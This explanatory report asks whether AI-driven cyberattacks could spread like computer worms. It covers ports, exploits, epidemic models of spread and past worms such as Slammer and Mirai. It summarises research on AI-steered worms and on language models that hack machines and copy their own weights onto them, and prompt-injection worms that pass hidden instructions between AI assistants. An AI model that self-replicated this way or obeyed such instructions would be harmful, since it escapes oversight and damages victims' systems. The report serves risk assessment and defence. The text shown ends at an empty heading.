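# Could AI-driven cyberattacks spread through internet servers like computer worms?

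## What ports, servers and computer worms are

A computer worm is malicious software that copies itself from one machine to another without a person directing each step. Worms have been a familiar problem since the Morris worm spread across the early internet in 1988. Language models that can find and exploit software flaws are much newer, and they could be combined with worms. In the scenario this report considers, an AI system breaks into a server that anyone on the internet can reach, copies itself or its tools onto it, and uses it to attack the next server. It repeats this until banks cannot move money, airlines cannot dispatch flights or phone networks stop carrying calls.

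How plausible this is depends a good deal on some rather dull facts about how machines accept connections.

### Open ports and exposed servers

Machines on the internet find each other by IP address, a number that works roughly like a street address. One machine may run dozens of programs that use the network, so data also carries a port number that determines which program receives it. *Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) Procedures for the Management* (Cotton, Eggert and colleagues, 2011) sets out the rules for assigning port numbers. They are 16-bit numbers, so there are 65,536 of them, and many services have a usual one, such as port 80 for web pages and port 23 for telnet, an old remote-login service. A port is open if a program is listening there, which means it is waiting for connections and answering them.

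A server is a machine that offers a service to others, and an exposed server is one that anyone on the internet can reach. A bank's website has to run on an exposed server so that its customers can use it. An open port lets strangers send requests to the server, but it does not by itself give them access to private data.

To take control of a machine through an open port, an attacker needs a flaw in the listening program, a mistake in its setup, or a working password. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists similar weaknesses in its *Internet Exposure Reduction Guidance*: misconfigured systems, default passwords and outdated software. The agency accepts that some systems must stay reachable, and advises organisations to protect those and take the rest offline. CISA notes elsewhere that many internet-connected industrial devices still accept their factory passwords,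 so anyone who finds one can get in without hacking it. According to a joint NSA and CISA list of common misconfigurations, printers, security cameras and internet phones often have the same problem.

The telecoms company Verizon studies thousands of break-ins each year. Its *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reported that 31% of breaches began with a software flaw, the first time in 19 years that flaws had overtaken stolen credentials. Credentials accounted for 13%, according to TechRadar's *Forget stolen passwords* (2026), which used the same data. A worm that can only exploit flaws therefore misses many of the ways human intruders get in.

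A worm can infect only machines that are both reachable and vulnerable, and these can be a small fraction of the machines running the software it attacks. In 2001, the Code Red worm infected about 360,000 of the estimated 10 million machines running Microsoft's web server software. *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* (Weaver, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) cites evidence that this may have been nearly every vulnerable copy reachable from the public internet.

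### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. An exploit is the code or procedure that takes advantage of the flaw. Finding a vulnerability and writing an exploit for it take different skills. Halstead and Righetti (2026) stress this difference in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* because an AI model may be good at one task and poor at the other. Their study comes from GovAI, an AI governance research non-profit.

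Exploits also vary widely in what they let an attacker do. Some work only if the attacker already has an account on the machine. The most useful kind for a worm allows remote code execution, which means an attacker elsewhere on the network can run programs of their choosing on the target. Most exploits are far more limited than what Halstead and Righetti call an "elite exploit", which allows remote code execution with administrator privileges or higher, needs no action from the user (not even visiting a web page), and works on more than 10 million systems.

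A zero-day is a vulnerability that the vendor does not know about. An n-day is one that the vendor has known about for n days. The vendor usually responds with a patch, an update that removes the flaw, but a patch protects only the machines that have it installed. The 2017 worm WannaCry, for instance, exploited a flaw for which a patch had been available for months.

This delay is still long. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) gives the median time to patch a vulnerability fully as 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier. Organisations had completely fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of those that attackers are known to use, down from 38%. Verizon's announcement emphasises AI and describes the time defenders have as shrinking from months to hours. Help Net Security is more cautious about the cause. It notes that the incidents date from November 2024 to October 2025, before the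 surge in AI-assisted hunting for flaws, and attributes most of the change to slow patching. Either way, attackers don't need a secret flaw to get into a large number of machines, because they can often use one made public a month ago.

### Firewalls, home routers and segmentation

Firewalls are one of several barriers that limit which machines can connect to which. A firewall passes or blocks traffic according to rules. For example, an organisation might let anyone on the internet connect to its web server on one port and block everything else.

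Home routers have a similar effect, partly by accident. Through network address translation, a household's laptops, phones and televisions usually share a single public address, and the router keeps track of which device each connection belongs to. The router generally drops connections started from outside because it doesn't know which device should receive them, unless it has a port mapping, a standing rule that forwards a given port to a given device. Users can set up port mappings by hand, but some devices create them automatically, which can expose a household camera to the internet without its owner knowing.

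Segmentation applies the same idea inside an organisation. It divides the network into parts so that a break-in in one does not give access to the others. According to IEEE's *Computer worms*, this is valuable because a captured machine can no longer reach every internal address. Without segmentation, one firewall mistake can expose the whole network. Weaver and colleagues point out that a worm that preferentially scans nearby addresses can use a single hole in a firewall to search the entire local network behind it.

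### How a worm spreads

A worm finds a machine, gains control of it, copies itself onto it and starts the copy running. The copy then does the same.

The simplest way for a worm to find machines is scanning, which means trying addresses in order or at random. Scanning is conspicuous because few legitimate programs contact thousands of unfamiliar machines in a row. The worm's author can instead supply a list of targets prepared in advance. Or the worm can read the captured machine's records of the machines it deals with, as the Morris worm did when so few internet addresses were in use that most random guesses would have reached no machine. This last method is harder to spot because the captured machine contacts those machines anyway.

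A worm takes control of a computer with an exploit or a password. Its code may travel with the exploit, or the exploit may make the computer download the rest of the worm, as Blaster did in 2003. The new copy then has to start running. Many email worms started only when somebody opened an attachment, which could take days. Code Red started at once because it broke into web server programs that were always running. Weaver and colleagues rank this self-activation as the fastest way for a worm to start.

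A worm's payload is the part that does anything other than spread, such as encrypting files, stealing data or opening a way in for later. In the 2003 survey, worms most commonly had no payload or one that did not work. Broken payloads are common because a worm can still spread with a mistake in its payload, while a mistake in the spreading code usually stops it.

The exploit can also be replaced. The Slapper worm's author put a new exploit into the code of an earlier worm, Scalper. Code for scanning and copying can be kept ready for years, so the exploit is the scarce part, which helps explain why people who study worms worry about AI systems that write exploits.

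Worms can be confused with viruses. In *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops*, written for the US standards agency NIST, Souppaya and Scarfone (2013) define a virus as malware that inserts copies of itself into other programs or files and often needs a user to open them. A worm is self-contained and usually runs without a user's help. The type most relevant here is what they call a "network service worm", which spreads through a vulnerability in a service listening on the network. They also warn that much real malware mixes the categories, and they advise organisations not to spend much time sorting it.

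A botnet is a large set of infected machines under one attacker's control. A worm is one way to build a botnet, but a worm that only wipes disks does not create one. *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) describes how a botnet's owner can flood targets with traffic until they fail, and steal or corrupt data on a large scale.

### Where the AI comes in

"AI worm" can mean at least three different things, and evidence about one of them does not automatically carry over to the others.

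In an AI-built worm, an AI finds the vulnerability or writes the exploit before release, but the worm itself is an ordinary program with no AI in it. Halstead and Righetti estimate the risk only from worms of this sort, which cannot rewrite themselves after release. Such a worm can be tiny and spread very fast. Slammer, a 2003 worm built without AI, fit into a single packet, the small unit in which networks carry data. But an AI-built worm has a fixed set of exploits, so machines patched against them are safe from it.

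An AI-steered worm uses a language model as it spreads to choose how to attack each machine, based on what it finds there. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, contrast the "encoded logic" of older worms with the "generated logic" of this kind. If one flaw is patched, the worm can try a weak password or a misconfigured file share. But each decision takes computing time, so the worm will be far slower per machine than Slammer was. It also needs a working connection to a model throughout, and if the model runs on a commercial service, the provider can cut off the worm's access.

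A self-copying model removes that dependence by installing its own files on the machines it breaks into and running there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the task into hacking a machine and copying the model onto it. The copy has to include the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the software that lets it run commands, and the prompt that gives it its task. The attacker therefore needs to have the weights, which in practice means using an open-weight model, one that anyone can download.

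Running a copied model also takes suitable hardware. The smallest model that Air and colleagues copied successfully has 27 billion parameters, which take up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes each. It ran on a data-centre graphics chip that an ordinary web server does not have. Designs can get round this by giving machines different roles. The prototype that Guan and colleagues built at the University of Toronto copies its model to captured machines with strong enough chips, and weaker machines send their queries to those.

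### Text that spreads between AI assistants

Some of the best-known work on "AI worms" is about text that spreads through AI assistants, rather than programs that spread through servers. In the Morris II experiment, summarised in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), an email contained instructions that an AI email assistant followed and then copied into its own outgoing messages, where another assistant could pick them up. *ClawWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar attack on OpenClaw, a popular program for running personal AI agents. The later version of the paper, *AgentWorm* (2026), reports success in 63% of 2,250 trials. *AI Worming through Word* (Willison, July 2026) describes a case found by Håkon Måløy, in which hidden instructions pass from one Word document to the next through Microsoft's Copilot assistant.

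These attacks are real, and a hijacked assistant with wide access to a company's files could do damage. But the attacks spread only where AI assistants read one another's output. Zhang and colleagues explicitly exclude conventional software exploits, and a bank's payment server with no assistant on it would never be exposed to such text.

### Four things that have to go right for the attacker

Four steps must all succeed for an AI-driven worm to stop flights or payments. The first is entry into at least one exposed server, which is probably the easiest of the four because organisations are slow to patch their software.

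The attack must also spread from one machine to others. The method that worked on the first machine, or a new one that the AI devises, has to work on many more before defenders can patch or disconnect them. A hundred separate break-ins by different hackers would not count as this kind of spread, even if they badly harmed the victims.

The worm must then reach the systems that run a service. A bank's public website and the system that settles its payments are usually on different machines, and the firewalls and network segmentation between them may or may not stop the worm.

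Finally, the harm has to last. An outage is only a nuisance if a restart fixes it, but a server that has lost its data and backups can stay down for weeks.

The steps form a chain, so the chance of the whole scenario is the chance of entry, times the chance of spread given entry, and so on through the remaining steps. With invented numbers, four steps at 50% each give about 6%, and four at 90% give about 66%. Modest disagreements about each step can therefore produce a large disagreement about the whole scenario. A fast worm can also do damage without completing every step, by producing so much traffic that networks fail and services go down on machines it never infected. Halstead and Righetti expect recovery from that kind of damage to be quicker and easier than from a worm that wipes or encrypts data.

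## What mathematical models say about how fast a worm spreads

Researchers have applied epidemiologists' equations for the spread of disease to malicious software since at least 1991. The simplest epidemic model assumes that any infected individual can reach any vulnerable one, which fits some worms better than it fits people. Slammer and Code Red, for example, chose addresses at random from the whole internet, so any infected machine could reach more or less any vulnerable one.

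### The basic equation

Suppose that N machines have the flaw a worm exploits, and let i be the share of them that the worm has infected so far. Each infected machine tries r addresses a second, picked at random. IPv4, the addressing system of the time and still in wide use, has 2³² addresses (about 4.3 billion), so each try has a chance of N/2³² of reaching a vulnerable machine. One infected machine therefore finds

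β = rN / 2³²

vulnerable machines a second. Some of those already have the worm, and infecting them again gains nothing. Only the share 1 − i is new, which gives

di/dt = βi(1 − i)

The left side is the speed at which the infected share grows. The right side includes i because every infected machine searches for new targets, and 1 − i because those searches find fewer uninfected machines as the worm spreads. Moore, Shannon and colleagues use the equation in this form in *Internet Quarantine*, a 2003 paper on containing worms. Staniford and colleagues fitted an equivalent equation to Code Red in 2002.

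The solution is an S-shaped curve:

i(t) = e^β(t−T) / (1 + e^β(t−T))

where T is the moment at which the worm holds half its targets. Early on, 1 − i is close to 1 and growth is exponential, with a doubling time of ln 2/β, or about 0.69/β. Growth is fastest at the halfway point and then flattens as targets run out. Most of the outbreak passes while the worm is still small. Going from one machine to 10,000 takes more than 13 doublings, and going from 10,000 to 75,000 takes fewer than three.

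The curve is an average, and how fast a particular outbreak spreads depends a good deal on luck in the first few infections. When Moore and colleagues simulated 100 outbreaks of a worm like Code Red, the worm infected an average of 55% of its targets within four hours, but about 80% or more in the fastest 5% of simulations.

### Slammer and Code Red

Slammer is a good test of the model because all the inputs are known. Early in the outbreak, each infected machine sent about 4,000 scans a second, and at least 75,000 machines were vulnerable. The rate at which an infected machine found new victims, β, was therefore 4,000 × 75,000 / 2³², or about 0.07 a second. That is one new victim about every 14 seconds, so the number of infected machines should have doubled every 10 seconds.

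*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) gives a measured doubling time of 8.5 seconds, give or take one. With three inputs, the model comes very close to that. The remaining gap is easy to explain, since 75,000 machines is a minimum and about 88,000 would give 8.5 seconds. The paper also equates this doubling time with seven infections per machine per minute, but at that rate 8.5 seconds is the average wait between one machine's infections. Because new copies start searching too, the number of infected machines would double in about six seconds.

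The model fit only the early spread. On these numbers, Slammer should have infected 90% of its targets in a little over three minutes, but it took about ten because its own traffic congested the network and slowed it down. Without congestion, 75,000 machines each sending 4,000 scans a second would have produced 300 million scans a second, but the observed peak was 55 million.

Code Red spread far more slowly than Slammer, although it infected more machines. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) attributes the difference to how the worms sent their attacks. Slammer's whole attack fitted in one packet, which an infected machine could send without waiting for a reply, so only the speed of its connection limited how fast it could send more. Code Red had to open a connection and wait for a reply before sending its attack. It made about a hundred attempts in parallel, but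 each could wait 21 seconds if nothing was listening at the address.

Moore, Shannon and claffy, in *Code-Red*, observed about 11 probes a second from each infected machine and counted 359,000 infected machines in under 14 hours. Those figures give 3.3 new infections per machine per hour and a doubling time of 13 minutes. The curve that Staniford and colleagues fitted to the real outbreak gives only 1.8 new infections per machine per hour and a doubling time of 23 minutes. (The Slammer papers give Code Red's doubling time as 37 minutes, but that may be the average wait between infections.) The calculated rate is probably too high because 359,000 counts every machine infected during the day, and fewer were available at any one moment. Many seem to have been office desktops that people switched off in the evening.

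With the fitted rate, the model again predicts the timing well. It predicts that the worm takes about seven hours to spread from a single infected machine to half the total. Code Red began spreading in earnest at around 10:00 UTC, and the fitted halfway point falls just before 17:00.

### When a worm dies out

So far infected machines stay infected forever. In practice, owners clean them, patch them or pull the plug. Let γ be the rate at which this happens, so that 1/γ is the average time a machine spends infected, and let s be the share of machines that are still vulnerable and uninfected. Then

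di/dt = βsi − γi = i(βs − γ)

Since i is positive, the number of infected machines grows only while βs is larger than γ, that is, while s is above γ/β. At the start, nearly every target is uninfected, so s is close to 1 and the condition is that β is larger than γ. The ratio β/γ is how many machines each infected machine infects before somebody removes it. If it is below 1, the worm dies out. *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis* (Zou, Gong and Towsley, 2002) gives the same threshold, which comes from a classic epidemic model by Kermack and McKendrick.

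To make Slammer die out, defenders would have had to remove infected machines within about 14 seconds on average, compared with about 33 minutes for Code Red. Patching machines beforehand would also have reduced β, but the slower the removal, the more machines they would have had to patch. If cleaning up a machine takes a day on average, Code Red dies out only if fewer than about 8,300 machines are vulnerable, which means patching almost 98% of those originally vulnerable.

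The condition can also be stated as a limit on probes. *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*, by Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi, treats an outbreak as a branching process, in which each infected machine infects a random number of others, and bases an automatic containment scheme on it. About one in 57,000 of Slammer's random probes reached a vulnerable machine. A network that cut off every infected machine well before its 57,000th probe would have kept the average number of new infections per machine below one.

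Actual patching fell far short of these thresholds. Code Red was designed to stop spreading at the end of 19 July 2001, and it resumed on 1 August. Staniford and colleagues found that its infection rate had dropped from 1.8 to 0.7 an hour, and inferred that owners had fixed slightly more than half the machines in between. But Moore and colleagues, who directly checked 10,000 of the originally infected machines every day, found only about 32% patched before the second outbreak, rising to 64% after it began. The worm still infected about 275,000 machines on 1 August.

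Zou and colleagues' model also accounts for the patching of machines that the worm had not yet reached and for congestion that slowed the worm. It reproduces a fall in Code Red's scanning during its last hours on 19 July, which the basic equation cannot do. It also implies that by 19:00 UTC the worm had infected about 60% of the vulnerable machines online, whereas Staniford's team had concluded that it had found nearly all of them. A worm can therefore appear to have run out of targets when human countermeasures are slowing its spread.

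### How quickly defenders have to react

*Internet Quarantine* examines how to stop a worm by blocking its traffic. Moore and colleagues simulated a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and 10 probes a second. They counted the worm as contained if, with 95% certainty, it infected no more than 1% of the vulnerable machines in 24 hours. They first assumed, unrealistically, that every machine on the internet takes part in the defence.

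Blacklisting blocks all traffic from addresses known to be infected. In the model, it worked only if the system reacted within 20 minutes of each infection, which is 1/β for this worm, the time an infected machine needs to find its next victim. Content filtering blocks any traffic that matches the worm's code. It worked even if the system took up to two hours to react, because one sample of the worm is enough to block every copy, while a blacklist must add each newly infected machine separately.

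Faster worms leave much less time to react. At 100 probes a second, blacklisting had to start within three minutes, and filtering within 18, to keep infections to 10%. At 1,000 probes a second, filtering had to start within about two minutes. Slammer was roughly this fast, since 75,000 machines making 4,000 scans a second spread a worm like 360,000 machines making about 830. Many sites began blocking Slammer's port within an hour, but by then the worm had infected almost every machine it could.

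Slammer was also easy to block, because few people needed the port it used. According to the Slammer papers, if it had used the port for ordinary web traffic, blocking that port might have done more harm than the worm.

Partial defences do much worse. With a two-hour reaction time, filtering at the edge of 75% of customer networks still let the Code Red-like worm infect more than a quarter of its targets. Filtering inside the 40 best-connected internet providers held it below 5%, because most traffic passes through them. But when the worm sent 100 probes a second, even filtering inside the top 100 providers could not keep infections below 18%, however fast they reacted. Those providers covered 99.7% of the routes between vulnerable networks, but the worm still spread through the remaining 0.3%.

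These simulations are more than twenty years old, and automatic blocking is much better now. But the time limits depend on the worm's speed, so a worm as fast as Slammer would still leave people no time to make decisions.

### What AI changes

The equation stays the same for an AI-built worm, which runs no AI as it spreads. AI could help the worm's author find a flaw in more widely used software or put several exploits into one worm, and either would increase N. An exploit at the bottom of Halstead and Righetti's "elite" category works on 10 million systems. If all of them were reachable, which is unlikely, a worm that used such an exploit and sent only 10 probes a second, as Code Red did, would double the number of infected systems every 30 seconds.

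Speed also makes less common software a practical target. Moore and colleagues argued in both Slammer papers that a worm this fast could infect a population of 20,000 machines in under an hour, and that attackers previously had little reason to target populations that small.

An AI-steered worm faces a harder trade-off between how many machines it can infect and how long it spends on each. It can try many weaknesses on each machine, so more machines are vulnerable to it. Code Red infected about 6% of the machines running Microsoft's web server, based on a survey count of 6 million cited by Zou and colleagues (another estimate is 10 million). A worm that could break into 60% of them would have ten times as many targets, and could spend ten times as long on each address without spreading any more slowly. But the AI's reasoning makes each attempt take far more than ten times as long. Slammer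 tried about 57,000 addresses in the 14 seconds it took to find a victim, while the Toronto prototype built by Guan and colleagues needs hundreds of calls to a language model for each target.

Even if every attack succeeded, a worm would have to break into each machine in 14 seconds to spread as fast as Slammer. To match Code Red, it could take 33 minutes per attack, or about 17 minutes if half the attacks failed.

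Copying the model takes time too. Slammer's packet was 404 bytes, which a 100 Mbit/s connection sends in about 30 microseconds. A model with 27 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits each, is about 14 gigabytes and takes 19 minutes on the same connection. At two bytes per parameter, it takes over an hour. If copying were the only delay, a worm carrying the smaller version could still double the number of infected machines every 19 minutes, slightly faster than Code Red did. A worm can also avoid most of the copying by letting weaker machines query stronger ones, as the Toronto design does. The time the model spends reasoning is more likely to be the main bottleneck.

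The Toronto counts give a rough estimate of how slow that is. Starting from one machine, the worm reached half of a 33-machine test network in about five days and copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines in seven days. If the number of infected machines doubled at a steady rate, the doubling time would be 1.2 days based on the first figure and 1.6 days based on the second. The S-curve, which accounts for the shrinking number of targets, lowers the first estimate to about one day.

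| Worm | Doubling time | From 1 machine to 75,000 at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer (measured) | 8.5 seconds | just over 2 minutes |
| Code Red (fitted) | 23 minutes | about 6 hours |
| Toronto prototype (rough estimate) | 1 to 1.6 days | 16 to 26 days |

The last row is much less reliable than the other two. A worm can double only five times in a network of 33 machines, and Guan and colleagues describe the early growth as linear, not exponential. Growth may have been linear partly because all the copies shared a fixed pool of chips, which could handle about ten requests at once per experiment. New copies therefore helped the worm reach more machines but added no computing power. On a real network, computing power would grow only when the worm captured machines with strong chips, which may be rare.

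The worm also looked faster in the test than it would be elsewhere because every machine had a planted weakness, every machine could reach every other, and nobody was defending them. However, the test used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single chip, and the researchers expect better models and hardware to shorten the times. The pace can also jump, as it did in one run that they left out of their results. A packaging mistake gave the worm the test network's administrator passwords, and it spread rapidly because it no longer had to work out how to get into each machine.

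If the estimate is roughly right, defenders could stop such a worm by removing infected machines within about a day and a half to two days on average. A well-staffed company might manage that, but many organisations would not, given that the median time to patch a flaw fully is 43 days. An attacker could also skip most of the slow beginning by starting from a botnet. A worm that started with 10,000 machines would reach 75,000 in three to five days at the Toronto pace.

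An AI-steered worm also weakens two of the defenders' advantages, content filtering and immunity. Content filtering relies on every copy of the worm looking alike. Moore and colleagues note that if each copy needed its own signature, filtering would be no better than blacklisting, and an AI-steered worm writes different attacks for different machines. Zou and colleagues rejected models in which cleaned machines can catch the same worm again, because a patched machine is usually safe from it. But an AI-steered worm might reinfect a patched machine through a different weakness. The infection can then persist in a share 1 − γ/β of machines. For example, if a machine stays infected for twice as long as the worm needs to infect another, half of the machines will be infected at any given time.

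### What the models leave out

The basic equation's biggest omission for banks and phone companies is network segmentation. It treats the vulnerable machines as one pool in which every machine can reach every other, and Staniford and colleagues say their version ignores spread behind firewalls. The equation can overestimate spread because firewalls keep a worm away from many vulnerable machines, or underestimate it because a worm that gets past a firewall may then spread very quickly inside. Code Red II, a separate worm released in August 2001, chose seven out of eight targets from addresses close to its own, which helped it spread within networks. Staniford's team found this kind of targeting much harder to model because vulnerable machines are clustered unevenly. Outside observers may also miss infections inside private networks. Moore and colleagues noticed 390 infected machines with addresses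 reserved for such networks, and suspected that many more were out of view.

Models with a constant γ also leave out changes in people's behaviour. In these models, people remove infected machines at the same rate throughout an outbreak, but the Code Red patching survey shows that they do little until the outbreak makes the news and then do a great deal at once.

The equation also uses the same scanning speed for every machine. The fastest Slammer machine that researchers observed sent 26,000 scans a second, more than six times the average. Speeds would vary even more with an AI-steered worm, because many of the captured machines might not be able to run the AI model.

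The calculations above assume IPv4. Its successor, IPv6, has 2¹²⁸ addresses, too many for random scanning to work. With that number in the formula for β, Slammer's doubling time would be more than a trillion times the age of the universe. However, many servers still have IPv4 addresses, and a worm can find others from a target list or a captured machine's records. An AI-steered worm attacks too few machines to rely on random addresses anyway, so IPv6 would slow it much less than it would slow Slammer.

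## What past worms did to banks, airlines and phone networks

The equations above predict how many machines a worm infects, not how much disruption it causes. A worm can infect a hundred thousand computers without delaying any flights, so past worms are better evidence about disruption. None of the worms below used AI, but several disrupted banks, airlines or phone companies.

| Worm | Way in | Patch beforehand? | Machines infected | What ended it |
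|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris, 1988 | Mail, user-lookup and remote-login services on Unix machines | No | About 6,000 | Disconnection and hurried fixes |
| Code Red, 2001 | Microsoft's web server | Yes, a month | About 360,000 | A built-in stop date, then patching |
| Slammer, January 2003 | Microsoft's database server | Yes, six months | At least 75,000 | Port blocking, restarts, patching |
| Blaster, August 2003 | A Windows service that takes requests from other machines | Yes, under four weeks | Estimates from 500,000 to over 8 million | Patching and clean-up tools |
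| Conficker, 2008 | Windows file sharing | Yes, about a month | About 10 million | Defenders cut off its owners' control |
| Mirai, 2016 | Telnet, with factory passwords | No patch; owners had to change the password | About 600,000 at its peak | Arrests, though variants survive |
| WannaCry, May 2017 | Windows file sharing | Yes, two months | About 230,000 | A kill switch |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | An update to accounting software, then Windows file sharing | Yes, for the file-sharing flaw | About 670,000 | It could not search for new networks |

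In six of the eight cases, the vendor had already patched the flaw. The infection counts vary a lot in quality. The Morris figure was a guess made at the time. The counts for the last two worms come from Halstead and Righetti, and their NotPetya figure originally came from one anonymous expert who had worked on the clean-up at several large companies in Ukraine.

### Slammer

The Slammer worm reached banks, airlines and phone networks by accident. It began to spread just before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft's database program, SQL Server 2000. Moore and colleagues recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour. They treat this as a minimum, because mistakes in the worm's random-number code kept some copies from probing the addresses they were monitoring. The antivirus company F-Secure put the number at up to 200,000, according to Datamation's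 *Internet Recovering from Slammer Attack*. The worm had no payload, so it did not delete or steal anything.

The best-known victim was Bank of America. According to a news report from that weekend, reposted as Vumetric's *Internet Worm Hits Airline, Banks* (2003), the bank said most of its 13,000 cash machines could not process transactions for part of Saturday. Other accounts, including CU Times' *SQL Slammer Worm Races Through Internet Hits Online Banking ATMs* (2003), round this up to all 13,000. In ATM Marketplace's *BofA ATMs impacted by computer worm* (2003), the bank's spokeswoman said that for a while customers could not use the machines and staff could not look up customer information. Many of the machines, perhaps most, were working again by mid-afternoon, and she expected the rest to recover that day. According to the Taipei Times (2003), the worm had simply clogged the bank's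 network, and there were no reports of stolen money or exposed customer records.

Other financial firms also had trouble. The head of the industry's threat-sharing group said many members were affected but would not give details. A researcher in Vancouver told eWeek that the city lost large numbers of cash machines and shop payment terminals for a couple of hours. The website of Countrywide, a mortgage lender, was still down on Monday. The largest cash-machine network for US credit unions, with 15,000 machines, told CU Times that it had no problems, although a US network of similar size failed that day under the same worm.

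Continental Airlines delayed and cancelled flights because, its spokesman said, the worm had overwhelmed its online ticketing system and check-in kiosks. It is unclear how many flights Continental cancelled, and official accounts add little. In *Information Security*, Dacey (2003) told Congress about cancelled flights on behalf of its audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), but was repeating an early version of the study by Moore and colleagues. That study relied on press reports for the cash-machine and emergency-call failures.

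The emergency-call failure happened at a centre near Seattle that served two police departments and at least 14 fire departments. CBS News reported that dispatchers used paper and pencil for hours. Moore and colleagues specify that the data-entry terminals had failed, which is much less alarming than callers being unable to get through.

In South Korea, which had about 12% of the infected machines, the communications minister spoke of a "total internet breakdown", according to New Scientist's *"Slammer" worm chokes the internet*. South Korean authorities first suspected a coordinated attack on the national telecoms network. Reports disagree about how badly Finland's telephone system was hit; the Taipei Times called it "affected" and Datamation called it "down". The core of the internet mostly kept working. Moore and colleagues found that most large backbone networks seemed stable throughout,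 although F-Secure believed the worm had knocked out as many as five of the 13 root name servers, which sit at the top of the system that turns website names into addresses.

Slammer was easy to remove because it existed only in a machine's memory. A restart erased it, and the patch stopped it from coming back. Much of the traffic had subsided by Saturday evening, although eWeek noted that many systems stayed down into Monday.

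### How a database worm stopped cash machines

Slammer could stop even cash machines that did not run Microsoft's database software. Each infected server scanned as fast as its connection allowed, so one or two could fill the link that the whole building relied on. The traffic also crashed some routers and switches, probably because it went to so many different addresses that the equipment ran out of memory or processing power. Moore and colleagues attribute the large majority of Slammer's disruptions to floods of this kind inside the victims' own networks. They add that causing such a flood takes no administrator privileges, so an intruder with limited control of a few machines could do it deliberately.

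The security expert Bruce Schneier argued that before Slammer, no specialist could have told you that Bank of America's cash machines were exposed to a flaw in a database program. In *Blaster and the Great Blackout* (2003), he concluded that talk of cyberterrorism was hype, since nobody understood these dependencies well enough to cause a catastrophe deliberately. That is a fair point about attackers in 2003, but it is less comforting for defenders, because they don't know what their systems depend on either, and an attacker who spreads everywhere doesn't need to know.

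Slammer's infection of Davis-Besse, a nuclear power plant in Ohio, falls outside the three sectors but is the best-documented example because a regulator investigated it. The plant's reactor was shut down at the time. The plant's owner had a firewall that blocked the port Slammer used, but according to a notice from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, NRC (2003), a consultant's private line connected to the owner's corporate network behind the firewall. The worm infected the consultant's company, spread over that line into the corporate network and then reached the plant's network, where its traffic stopped computers from communicating.

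Operators lost a display of safety readings for nearly five hours and the plant's process computer for just over six. The systems that controlled and protected the reactor kept working. Staff took the infected server off the network, patched it and reconnected it. The plant's computer engineers had not known a patch existed. The IT staff had dealt with an earlier order about outside connections that bypass firewalls, but nobody had told the engineers about it. Afterwards the plant put a firewall between its network and the corporate one. In testimony the following year, GAO said Slammer had reportedly blocked traffic on the control networks of at least five other utilities.

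The bank and airline failures also came through ordinary servers and shared connections, and there is no sign that Slammer tampered with account records or flight systems. Banks and airlines therefore can't count on obscure or specialised core systems to protect them, because Slammer didn't need to break into those systems to disrupt service.

### Morris, Code Red and Blaster

The Morris worm had caused a similar kind of overload 15 years earlier. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, programmed it to check whether a machine already had a copy, but to install another anyway one time in seven. Machines filled up with copies until they were too slow to use. The worm hit universities, research laboratories and military sites. Banks and airlines did not yet depend on the internet, so the case is not much of a guide to how they would fare.

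The US government responded by funding the CERT Coordination Center, a team that helps organisations deal with attacks. Its director later said in *Testimony of Richard D. Pethia* that days passed between the first sighting of the Code Red worm and widespread damage. Nimda, a worm released two months after Code Red, took under an hour, and Slammer took minutes.

Code Red defaced websites and made infected servers flood the White House's site with traffic. It also crashed some routers, home internet modems and printers that it could not infect, whose small built-in web servers failed when the worm tried to attack them. Dacey blames Code Red, Code Red II and SirCam together for shutting down websites, slowing internet service and disrupting businesses and government. It is hard to work out how much of this each one caused. SirCam mostly spread by email, and GAO had judged in 2001 that it was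 a greater threat to home users than the Code Red worms were.

Blaster attacked Windows computers in August 2003 and made many of them restart repeatedly. Three days after it appeared, a blackout hit the north-eastern United States and Ontario, and some people suspected a connection. The official US–Canadian inquiry found no evidence that worms had significantly affected the power system. Other accounts of worm damage also call for caution, because an outage during an outbreak is easy to blame on the worm.

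Welchia, also called Nachi, followed a week later. Its author apparently meant it to help. It entered computers through the same flaw, removed Blaster and installed Microsoft's patch, but it searched for new machines so aggressively that it clogged networks itself. It also disabled Diebold cash machines at two financial institutions, which the company would not name. These machines ran Windows and were connected to the internet, according to Schneier, and machines that did not run Windows were unaffected. Unlike Bank of America's cash machines, they seem to have failed because they ran the vulnerable software themselves.

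### Two botnets: Conficker and Mirai

Conficker infected about 10 million machines, but the Ukrainian criminal group that built it to make money did little with them. The worm spread so widely that security researchers and police around the world were watching it, and Halstead and Righetti report that the group found it too risky to use for a major attack. Meanwhile, an alliance of companies and researchers registered the web addresses that infected machines were programmed to contact for instructions. Many machines stayed infected for years, but nobody could control them.

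Mirai is the main example of a worm that spread through household devices. It tried about 60 common factory usernames and passwords on internet-connected cameras, video recorders and routers. Restarting a device removed Mirai, but the device could be infected again within minutes if it kept its old password. In October 2016, attackers used a Mirai botnet to flood Dyn with traffic. Dyn translated website names into internet addresses for other companies, so Twitter, Netflix and many other sites became hard to reach for parts of a day, although their own servers were working normally.

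A month later, a variant of Mirai targeted home routers, and about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers lost their internet, phone or television service. The attempted infections failed but crashed the routers, and the company fixed the problem with restarts and a software update. A worm made for cheap household devices had disrupted a phone company by crashing equipment in customers' homes, while the company's central systems kept running.

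### WannaCry and NotPetya

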